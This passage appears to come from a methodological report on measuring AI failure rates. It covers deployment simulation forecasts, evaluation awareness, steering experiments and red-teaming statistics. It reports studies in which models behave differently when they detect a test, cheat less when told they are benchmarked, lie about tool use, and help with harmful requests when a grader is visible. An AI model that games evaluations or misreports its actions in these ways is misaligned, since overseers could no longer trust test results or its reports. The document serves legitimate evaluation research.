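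These percentages are 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were about extremism, where that test had found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no direction of change. Without these three cases, simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Simulation did better in every version, but the difference between 92% and 54% overstates its advantage. The 13 cases also could not have been picked out before release, because nobody knows then which rates will change by a factor of 1.5.

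The forecasts of the rates themselves had a correlation of 0.91 with the later rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. The correlation is high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, for example, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the later rates, compared with about 0.87 for the old rates of GPT-5.2, which anyone could have used as a forecast without running a simulation.

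Williams and colleagues made this comparison with a no-change forecast their main test for GPT-5.4, and simulation didn't pass it. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score penalizes a forecast according to how improbable it made the number of failures that OpenAI later observed. Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, show what happened:

| Category | No-change forecast (GPT-5.2's rate) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's rate in use |
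|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation anticipated that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. A no-change forecast can't anticipate such changes, which developers want to know about before a release. Simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

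The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched for something. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected this behaviour to become much rarer, but it became three times as common.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were made in retrospect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered. Williams and colleagues filed predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release, but these did not significantly beat either the challenging prompts or the no-change forecast. They then improved the simulation and filed new predictions on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results,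 they found two mistakes that had made the rival forecasts look worse than they were. Once these were corrected, simulation still beat the challenging prompts on average, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory.

OpenAI ran this study on its own models, with its own graders and with logs that outsiders can't see. The team deserves credit for publishing the failed comparison and both mistakes, but nobody else can repeat the main experiment.

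### Different prompts or a different environment?

When a forecast is wrong, either users' conversations have changed or the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. Because these are the right conversations, any difference from the rates in real use must come from the simulated environment or from chance. The difference between the results from GPT-5.2's conversations and those from GPT-5.4's then shows the effect of the change in conversations.

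Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the environment had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since corrected, between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users. The two sources of error can also offset each other, so a good forecast may be partly luck.

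This matters for the linking assumptions because limits on C and D cover only changes in the inputs. Even if a tester had proved that P equals Q, they would still have badly underestimated calculator hacking, because the same conversation had a different chance of producing it in the simulation than in ChatGPT.

The result is encouraging for the change in conversations. The factor of 2.5 in effect measures how much more or less common failures became because people were writing different things, though it applies to one release and to the worst of 20 categories. A tester willing to carry it over could multiply the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean prompts by 2.5 to get 0.25%. Using the full error, a factor of 21, would give a bound of 2.1%.

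### Simulated tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

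To check how realistic the result was, they showed a grader, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. When the tool simulator had no extra information, the grader picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With all four, the grader picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, so it did no better than guessing.

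This shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference, but there may still be one. For example, a simulated file system may return a plausible error message where the real one would have deleted a folder. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and simulated tools provides more direct evidence, as it gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for ChatGPT with its rates after release, but they don't report doing this for a new agent.

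### Can outsiders do the same with public conversations?

Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used. These conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent logs. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

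This is better than one might expect from conversations that were about two years old. It suggests that the rate of common kinds of misbehaviour doesn't depend much on the exact mix of prompts. Outsiders usually can't read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so Williams and colleagues also hid it from the grader. For the categories that depend on this reasoning, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may be a poorer guide to other companies' products.

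### What does a record of past forecasts add?

Without such a record, the tester has to assume that P is close enough to Q. The record shows how wrong this assumption was on earlier occasions. The rates after release come from P itself, so no amount of sampling from Q could supply them. But to apply the record to the next release, the tester has to assume that this release will resemble the earlier ones.

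Three releases are a small sample, and the 60 pairs of category and release aren't 60 independent tests, because all 20 forecasts for a release depend on the same users and software. If the next release is like the first three in every relevant way, each of the four is equally likely to have the largest error, so there is a 1 in 4 chance that the next one will have a larger error than any so far.

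The record of checked forecasts is also incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, uses deployment simulation to forecast that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that most other rates will stay about the same. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.2, but this figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations, so it leaves out any change in what users write. The card also states that nobody can fairly check the forecasts OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, because the simulation software has changed too much since then. Each improvement to the method makes past results less relevant to future forecasts.

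Some changes make past success a poor guide even if the record is long. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. If a new model can book flights, people will ask it to book flights, and conversations with its predecessor won't contain those requests. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so a good record on harassment is little evidence about a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. And the replays stop after one reply, so they don't include how users would have responded to the new model.

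Results also may not carry over when OpenAI tests a model on its own staff's work and then sells it to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI's employees mostly want their code to work, but outside customers may want other things. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

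Attackers are the hardest case for any linking assumption, because they look for the prompts on which the model fails. When one of them posts such a prompt online, thousands of people may copy it within a day, and P then rises on the prompts where p(x) is high. The total variation distance may hardly change, since these people are a tiny share of all users, but the number of failures can multiply. We can't predict this by replaying last month's conversations, because the attacks in them were mostly written for the old model.

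## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

A failure rate measured on prompts from the log applies to real use only if each prompt produces failures as often in the test as it would in use. Random selection can't guarantee this, because it only determines which prompts go into the test. It won't be true if the chatbot's answers depend on signs that it is being tested.

A system can behave differently in tests because some feature more common in tests than in use, such as an exam-style question, changes its output. This doesn't require cunning. The Avida programs that evolved to do worse in their test environment had no concept of a test. Researchers call a system's ability to recognize a test, or its reasoning about being in one, *evaluation awareness*.

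### A failure rate a hundred times too low

Suppose that a chatbot fails in 1% of real uses, that it recognizes 99% of tests, and that it never fails when it has recognized one. Only the remaining 1% of tests can produce a failure, so the measured rate is about

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

A tester who runs 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.30% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 1%. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. With a million prompts, the tester can expect about 100 failures and an interval from roughly 0.008% to 0.012%.

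The multiplication assumes that recognition is independent of failure, so that the chatbot fails on 1% of the tests it doesn't recognize, just as it does in real use. This may well be false. If the chatbot recognizes every test that contains a harmful request, and fails only on harmful requests, then the tests it doesn't recognize are all harmless and the measured rate is zero. If it doesn't recognize any of the prompts it fails on, the measured rate is the full 1%.

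A system may also suspect a test during ordinary use, and suspicion may make it behave worse instead of better. Let t be the share of tests in which the system suspects a test, and u the share of real uses in which it does. Let s be its failure rate when it suspects a test, and f its failure rate when it doesn't. If s and f are the same in tests as in use, then

failure rate in tests − failure rate in use = (t − u) · (s − f)

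In the example, t is 0.99, u and s are 0, and f is 1%, so the test result is 0.99 percentage points too low. The result is unbiased if the system suspects it is being tested equally often in tests and in real use, or if suspicion doesn't affect how often it fails. The researcher Igor Ivanov has built alignment tests meant to look like real use, and so he doesn't much mind if models always expect a test, as long as they can't tell tests from everything else.

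### Detecting a test, reasoning about it and acting on it

Williams and colleagues, who forecast misbehaviour by replaying old conversations, also measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They gave each finished transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use, a method that follows Needham and colleagues' *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). They compared the answers for GPT-5.2's real conversations, replays of those conversations, and traditional tests ranging from alignment scenarios to mathematics competition questions.

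The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 used the same clues while answering, because the detector was given the whole transcript and a direct question. Williams and colleagues therefore also used monitors to check the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before its answers. One monitor looked for statements that GPT-5.2 was in an alignment evaluation, and another looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the work. Such statements and metagaming were both much rarer than successful detection.

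The last column below applies the earlier formula to the alignment tests, assuming that the model fails 1% of the time when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. The failure rate in real use would be between 0.95% and 1% in every row.

| What counts as suspecting a test | Alignment tests | Real conversations | Failure rate the tests would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate detector labels the transcript an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 0–0.01% |
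| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% | 0.24–0.38% |
| The model states that it is in an evaluation | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% | 0.73–0.99% |

So the same tests could be almost worthless or only slightly misleading, depending on which measure best reflects what affects the answers. Measuring detection probably overstates the problem, and counting explicit statements may understate it, since a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences it. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

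Experiments on smaller models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, also suggest that a model's ability to detect tests is largely separate from its behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 37 open models chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' study. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in the original study, and 13 of the models did no better than chance. Much of the models' success came from recognizing formats. On prompts where the format no longer revealed the answer, the best score was 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness and its effects, only one was statistically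 significant.

A model's internal activations can also contain information that the model doesn't express. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used a simple *probe*, which scores the activations along one direction, to separate test questions from real ones. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe achieved a score of 0.79, while the model itself classified only 47.5% of the questions correctly. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because Manek reports its result at the best layer of each model. A probe also shows only that the information can be read from the activations, and the model may not be using it.

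### Does recognizing a test change behaviour?

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests. But the direction of the influence varies. Nayan and colleagues added short remarks to harmful requests and had a language model judge the answers of 35 open models. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those that mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those that called the situation real. Because both remarks reduced compliance, the effect of mentioning a grader can't be attributed simply to the models recognizing a test.

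What the model takes the test to be about seems to matter more. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, generated 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they produced the most talk of testing. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it took the user to be testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it took the user to be testing its safety. Prompts that look more dangerous may cause both the suspicion and the refusal, so Zhuang and Aranguri also intervened. They took reasoning that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about being tested, and let the model continue. A remark about testing the ability to follow complex instructions led to 21.9 percentage points more compliance than one about testing the ability to refuse. (Some passages in the paper state the direction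 the other way round, apparently by confusing compliance with refusal.)

Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI found that tests can make models look *less* safe than they are (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

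A likely reason is that many runs misjudged the purpose of the test. Runs whose reasoning correctly identified it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for runs that mistook it for a test of resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agents only that they were in an evaluation, performance didn't change significantly, but it rose substantially when they named the right purpose and fell substantially when they named the wrong one. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the size of the gap between them is less certain than the result of this experiment.

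A newer model did change its behaviour when simply told that it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice describes the post, which reports a couple of days' work, as very tentative. The figures come from a single environment, chosen because it had given the most telling result before. The 34% may also underestimate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in real use, because the model could have suspected a test without the extra line.

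Training can also make a system behave worse when it can tell that it is being tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 that trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments the researchers could find, so that it learned to cheat. It still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to help by telling it that its work would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. A test with a visible grader would overstate how often such a model helps terrorists in ordinary conversations.

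The difference s − f in the formula can therefore be negative, positive or close to zero, depending on the model and on what it infers the test is measuring. A tester can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model behaves better in tests.

### Inputs taken from real use

One remedy is to make tests so similar to real use that t and u are nearly equal. For GPT-5.2, each of the three rates of awareness in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the corresponding rate in real ones, so the detector would have flagged between about 2% and 14% of the replays. If the model never failed in flagged conversations and failed equally often in all others, the replays would understate the failure rate by at most about 9%. Under the same assumptions, the traditional tests would understate it by a factor of at least 86.

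However, this comparison replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations. A developer testing an unreleased model has to replay conversations from its predecessor, which may contain replies that the new model wouldn't have written. The forecast for GPT-5.4, which used its predecessor's conversations, is somewhat reassuring. It predicted that the model would mention being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the rate in real use was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2.

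That fall doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 was worse at detecting tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) states that this ability increases with each generation of models, and that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that even a replay of a real conversation is a test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. Testers therefore have to measure a test's realism again for each new model.

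Equal averages may also hide a difference in the conversations that matter most. According to a reply in the online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspect a test. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. If suspicion and failure occur in the same few conversations, the independence assumption is false, and a small difference in how the simulation handles errors could greatly change the measured rate.

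### Random checks of live traffic

After release, a company can draw finished conversations at random and grade them. The system has already answered and couldn't have predicted which conversations would be drawn, so being selected can't have changed what it did. It may suspect a test in some of these conversations, but on average it does so equally often in the ones the company doesn't draw. Here random selection removes the bias that arises when a system behaves differently because it can tell it is being tested.

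The system may still behave better because it expects somebody to be watching. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment in which ten models, most of them fairly old, followed rules more often when told their answers might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points. This doesn't bias the estimate from a random check, because the system has the same reason to expect monitoring in every conversation. But the estimate applies only as long as the system continues to have that reason.

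The guarantee also covers only conversations that the company could have sampled. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but none from business accounts. If the model can tell that it is working for a business, it may behave differently, and the sample wouldn't show it.

They also used the check to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. One that occurred in 0.003% of the sampled items would appear about 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found none and concluded that GPT-5.4 had no new kind above that rate. This conclusion assumes that their automated audit detects anything that appears ten times. The evidence for that is limited, mainly that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common misbehaviour, in an earlier model. Williams and colleagues add that graders often need honest written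 reasoning to spot deception, and that future models may not provide it.

One drawback is that users encounter the failures while the company is still collecting its sample. Another is that outsiders usually can't do the check because, as OpenAI points out, companies generally can't share private conversations with them.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also try to remove the system's suspicion that it is being tested. They look for a direction in the activations that is stronger in tests than in real use, suppress it with activation steering, and rerun the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing a feature associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more.

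Anthropic reported a similar result for another Claude model, in a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one direction that distinguished tests from conversations moderately increased misbehaviour, to a level above Claude Opus 4.5's but below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Random directions had much smaller effects, which is evidence that the increase didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

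A tester who uses the steered failure rate to estimate the failure rate in real use has to assume that the direction represents little besides suspicion of a test, and that suppressing it removes most of that suspicion. Zhuang and Aranguri give reasons to doubt both assumptions. They cite earlier work in which such directions overlapped with a model's representation of what the user intends, and in which unrelated directions suppressed awareness just as well. In their own experiment, steering Qwen3-32B away from awareness also changed the kind of awareness that remained. Among the answers that still mentioned a test, the share that didn't specify what was being tested rose from 18.5% to 41.9%.

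Steering is therefore more useful as a warning than as a measurement. If misbehaviour rises sharply when researchers suppress the system's suspicion that it is being tested, but not when they suppress random directions, they have good reason to distrust the original test. If it doesn't rise, they may have suppressed the wrong direction.

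## What can random red-teaming show?

Ordinary conversations contain few attacks, so a company that wants to know how its chatbot handles them has to get attacks from somewhere else. In random red-teaming, testers draw attacks at random from a source, such as attempts by hired people or the output of another language model, and run them on the chatbot. They may then claim that a certain kind of failure exists or that such failures are rare. The second claim needs much more evidence.

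### One failure settles that failures exist

Suppose that 1 of 5,000 random attacks gets the chatbot to explain how to make a poison. The testers repeat the attack and get the same kind of answer, and a chemist confirms that the instructions would work. This shows that the chatbot can give such instructions, and it would show this equally well if the testers had found the attack on an internet forum or typed it by accident.

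Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio between the hypothesis that the model can produce the harmful output under some procedure and the hypothesis that it can't under any. If the testers' procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success favours the first hypothesis by 1/ε to 1, or 1,000 to 1 when ε is 1 in 1,000. A clean run has a ratio close to 1 however long it is, because a model that produces the output only very rarely would probably pass too. Repeating the attack and asking a chemist both reduce ε, though repetition alone doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time.

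Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often use red-teaming as this kind of "existence proof", without trying to measure anything. Red-teaming can also reveal problems that nobody had thought of.

The figure of 1 in 5,000 is much less informative. It estimates the failure rate under whatever distribution the attacks came from, and if the source had contained more attacks about poisons, the testers might have found 50 failures. To claim that failures are rare, they need a distribution of attacks and a reason to think it resembles the attacks the chatbot will face. The same applies to the upper bound they would calculate if no attack had worked.

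Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, make a similar distinction for ordinary software. Someone looking for failures should choose unusual inputs, but someone who wants confidence in a program's daily performance has to imitate typical use. They add that tests that exposed a fault lose their significance once programmers have fixed it. Similarly, a chatbot test means little if the developer has already corrected the chatbot's answers to the test's prompts.

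### Random characters and Unix programs

The classic demonstration that random inputs can find failures began when a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. The rain put stray characters on the line, and these crashed programs he had expected to be reliable. Miller, Fredriksen and So then wrote a program called fuzz to produce random characters deliberately, which they described in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). Testing programs with such input is now called *fuzzing*.

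They tested 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of the Unix operating system, though they tried only one utility on one of those versions. The input streams were mostly 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long, some with control characters and some without. On the other six versions, between 24.5% (12 of 49) and 33.3% (25 of 75) of the utilities tested crashed or hung.

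Each percentage is the share of utilities that crashed on at least one of the streams. Miller and colleagues saved the inputs that caused crashes and used them to trace the bugs. One bug came from the same programming practice that had created a security hole used by the Internet worm, a program that had spread from computer to computer. But the percentages don't measure how often the utilities crashed in ordinary use, because people rarely type thousands of random characters.

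The test took little work because a computer can recognize a crash. Miller and colleagues didn't check whether the output of the other programs was correct. Hamlet and Taylor consider large-scale random testing impractical without an automatic way to judge results. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice doesn't crash, so random red-teaming needs a grader. It also needs better inputs than random characters. If each character is equally likely to be any of the 26 letters or a space, a string of six spells "poison" about once in 387 million tries. Most harmful answers require an intelligible request, so testers have to draw from a source that already produces sensible text.

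The same crude test is useful for comparisons over time. The Wisconsin researchers repeated it five years later and found that many utilities still crashed (*Fuzz Revisited*, 1995). A later retrospective, *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, concludes that results from nine Unix distributions had improved, but not enough. In *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, only 7% of 135 command-line utilities crashed, but 22 of 30 graphical applications crashed or hung. Comparisons of percentages from different years have to allow for changes in which programs were tested.

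### When does random choice find more faults?

The main alternative to random testing is *partition testing*, in which testers divide the possible inputs into categories and test each one. Red-teamers do something similar when they list kinds of harm and try a few attacks of each kind. Let pᵢ be the probability that a random test falls into category i, and θᵢ the failure rate within that category. The probability that n random tests find at least one failure is

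1 − (1 − Σ pᵢθᵢ)ⁿ

If the tester instead runs nᵢ tests in each category i, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ · (1 − θ₂)^n₂ · … · (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation in 1984. As Hamlet and Taylor describe the design, there were 25 or 50 categories. Partition testing used one test from each, and random testing used the same total number. Each category had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. The two methods did almost equally well, even though these assumptions seem to favour partition testing, since one test is almost certain to expose a bad category. With 25 categories, 32 random tests were as effective as one test per category. The random tests may still take less work, because nobody has to define the categories.

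Hamlet and Taylor varied the model's parameters and found that random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing in this model. They also noticed that the model was unrealistic. The simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than a released program should, and a category's failure rate was unrelated to how often random inputs reached it. When they made random inputs less likely to reach the failure-prone categories, the gap between the two methods widened. In one setting, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%. They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely.

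The formulas show how large the difference can be in either direction. Suppose testers can run at most 20 attacks and have sorted the possible attacks into 20 categories.

| Where the chatbot fails | Chance that 20 random attacks find a failure | Chance with one attack per category |
|---|---|---|
| On half the attacks in a category that makes up 0.1% of the source | 1% | 50% |
| On 2% of the attacks in a category that makes up 90% of the source | 30% | 2% |
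| On 2% of the attacks in every category | 33% | 33% |

Random choice finds more failures than partition testing when the failures are in a large category that partition testing tries only once, and fewer when they are concentrated in a small one. A tester can avoid partition testing's bad result in the second row by testing each category in proportion to its size. The chance of finding a failure is then at least as high as with simple random testing. But a category that makes up 0.1% of the source would get only one test in every thousand, so most of partition testing's advantage in the first row would disappear.

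Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, argued that earlier comparisons had favoured random testing by treating the failure rates as known. If the rates are uncertain, independent of one another and equal on average, partition testing is never worse than random testing, and it can be up to k times as likely to find a fault, where k is the number of categories. Suppose each of 20 categories independently has a 1% chance of failing on every attack and otherwise fails on none, and almost all the attacks in the source belong to one category. Nearly all the random tests then land in that category and give the same result, so the chance of finding a failure is about 1%. Running one test per category raises the chance to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also found that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency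 of partition testing were incorrect.

Red-teamers who want to find failures should therefore use whatever they know. Hamlet and Taylor recommend "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program likely to be bad, such as those written by the least experienced programmer or changed late in the project. They also regard partition testing as the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to turn up otherwise. The weakness of partition testing is that testers who don't know what the faults are can't know which categories would isolate them. Random attacks can reach a category the testers didn't think of, provided the source of the attacks contains it.

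These results concern the chance of finding at least one failure, and they are of little use for estimating the failure rate. In the first row of the table, the chatbot fails on 0.05% of the attacks in the source. If a tester runs one attack per category, finds one failure and reports a rate of 1 in 20, that rate is 100 times too high. The tester could weight the categories by their sizes, but a single test in a category gives almost no information about its failure rate. Hamlet and Taylor make the same point about tests that the system passes. One passed test in each of 100 categories gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, however well the tester chose the categories.

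### Where do the attacks come from?

A company can recruit people to attack its chatbot and then take a random sample of their attempts. The sample fairly represents what those people did with the instructions, time and payment they received. If the company pays for each success, the recruits have a reason to repeat whatever has already worked. Their attempts may differ from those of a fraudster, who has one goal, may spend weeks on it, and doesn't care whether the attempt interests the company.

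Testers can also prompt a language model to write attacks. Its outputs come from a definite probability distribution, so testers can draw as many as they like, and others can repeat the test with the same model and settings. But the distribution depends on the prompt, the temperature and the model's training. If the attacks are all variations on 50 basic ideas, even 10,000 of them provide little evidence about how the tested system would respond to a different idea.

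Finally, testers can randomly vary the wording or format of known attacks. This is a good way to find out whether a company has fixed a weakness or only blocked one version of an attack. But all the variations resemble attacks that somebody has already tried.

None of these is a random sample of what real attackers do. Testers would need a large collection of real attacks to draw one, which they still lack. A company could search its own logs for attacks, but somebody would have to recognize them, and attackers adapt to each new model.

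A failure rate measured on attacks from an artificial source can still show, for example, whether a new version resists the same attacks better than the old one. But the ranking of two models may depend on the source. Suppose model A fails on 10% of role-playing attacks and 1% of attacks in rare languages, while model B fails on 2% and 4%. If 80% of the generated attacks use role-play and the rest use rare languages, A fails on 8.2% of them and B on 2.4%. If 90% of real attacks use rare languages and the rest use role-play, A fails on 1.9% and B on 3.8%. Forecasts of the worst attack in a larger deployment also depend on the source when they start from sampled attacks.

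### What does an attack success rate measure?

Red-teamers often report an *attack success rate*. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that this is usually the share of *goals* the attackers achieved, such as getting help with a phishing website, rather than the share of attempts that worked. They also observe that studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

They treat each success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense. The second, *measurement validity*, is that the reported rates measure those probabilities.

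Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues that compared two attack methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate generated eight outputs for each request under each of 49 combinations of settings. A scoring model picked the most promising of these 392 outputs, and the grader then judged that one. The other method took 500 steps to search for text to add to the request, but then generated only one output. The 89% therefore estimates how often the best of 392 tries succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single try does.

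If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

A method that almost never works can therefore reach a success rate of 98% if it is tried enough times. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. The 89% may be the right figure for an attacker who can try 392 times and recognize a success, but it doesn't show that the method is better than the one with 31%.

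The effect of more tries also depends on the chatbot's randomness. Suppose a single try succeeds for 20% of requests on average. If the same fifth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries is still 20%. If every request has a 20% chance on each try, that share is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated part of the experiment with 100 requests. The single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests had at least a small chance of success. They also ran another study's 160 plain requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat, at a temperature of 2 and without any attack technique. At least one output succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 techniques in that study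 had reached 88%, though with a different grader.

A comparison can also lack measurement validity. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, are hardly harmful, so a chatbot that answers them hasn't failed. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

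Graders can also make more mistakes with one model than with another. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

(share of real successes caught) · α + (share of failed attacks wrongly counted) · (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader judges about 80% of each model's outputs correctly. For the first model, the grader catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second model therefore looks less safe, although attacks succeed equally often against both. Using the same grader for both models, or graders with the same overall accuracy, isn't enough for a fair comparison. Testers have to measure the two kinds of error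 separately for each model.

### How much does a failed attack show?

Even a valid success rate doesn't tell testers how much they learn when an attack fails. Kaur argues that this depends on how often the same procedure would succeed against models of each kind. Let q₁ be the probability that it succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one, where "safe" means that the risk is acceptable, not that no attack ever works. The *discrimination* of the procedure, the evidence from one failed trial, is

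κ = | log₂ [ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ] |

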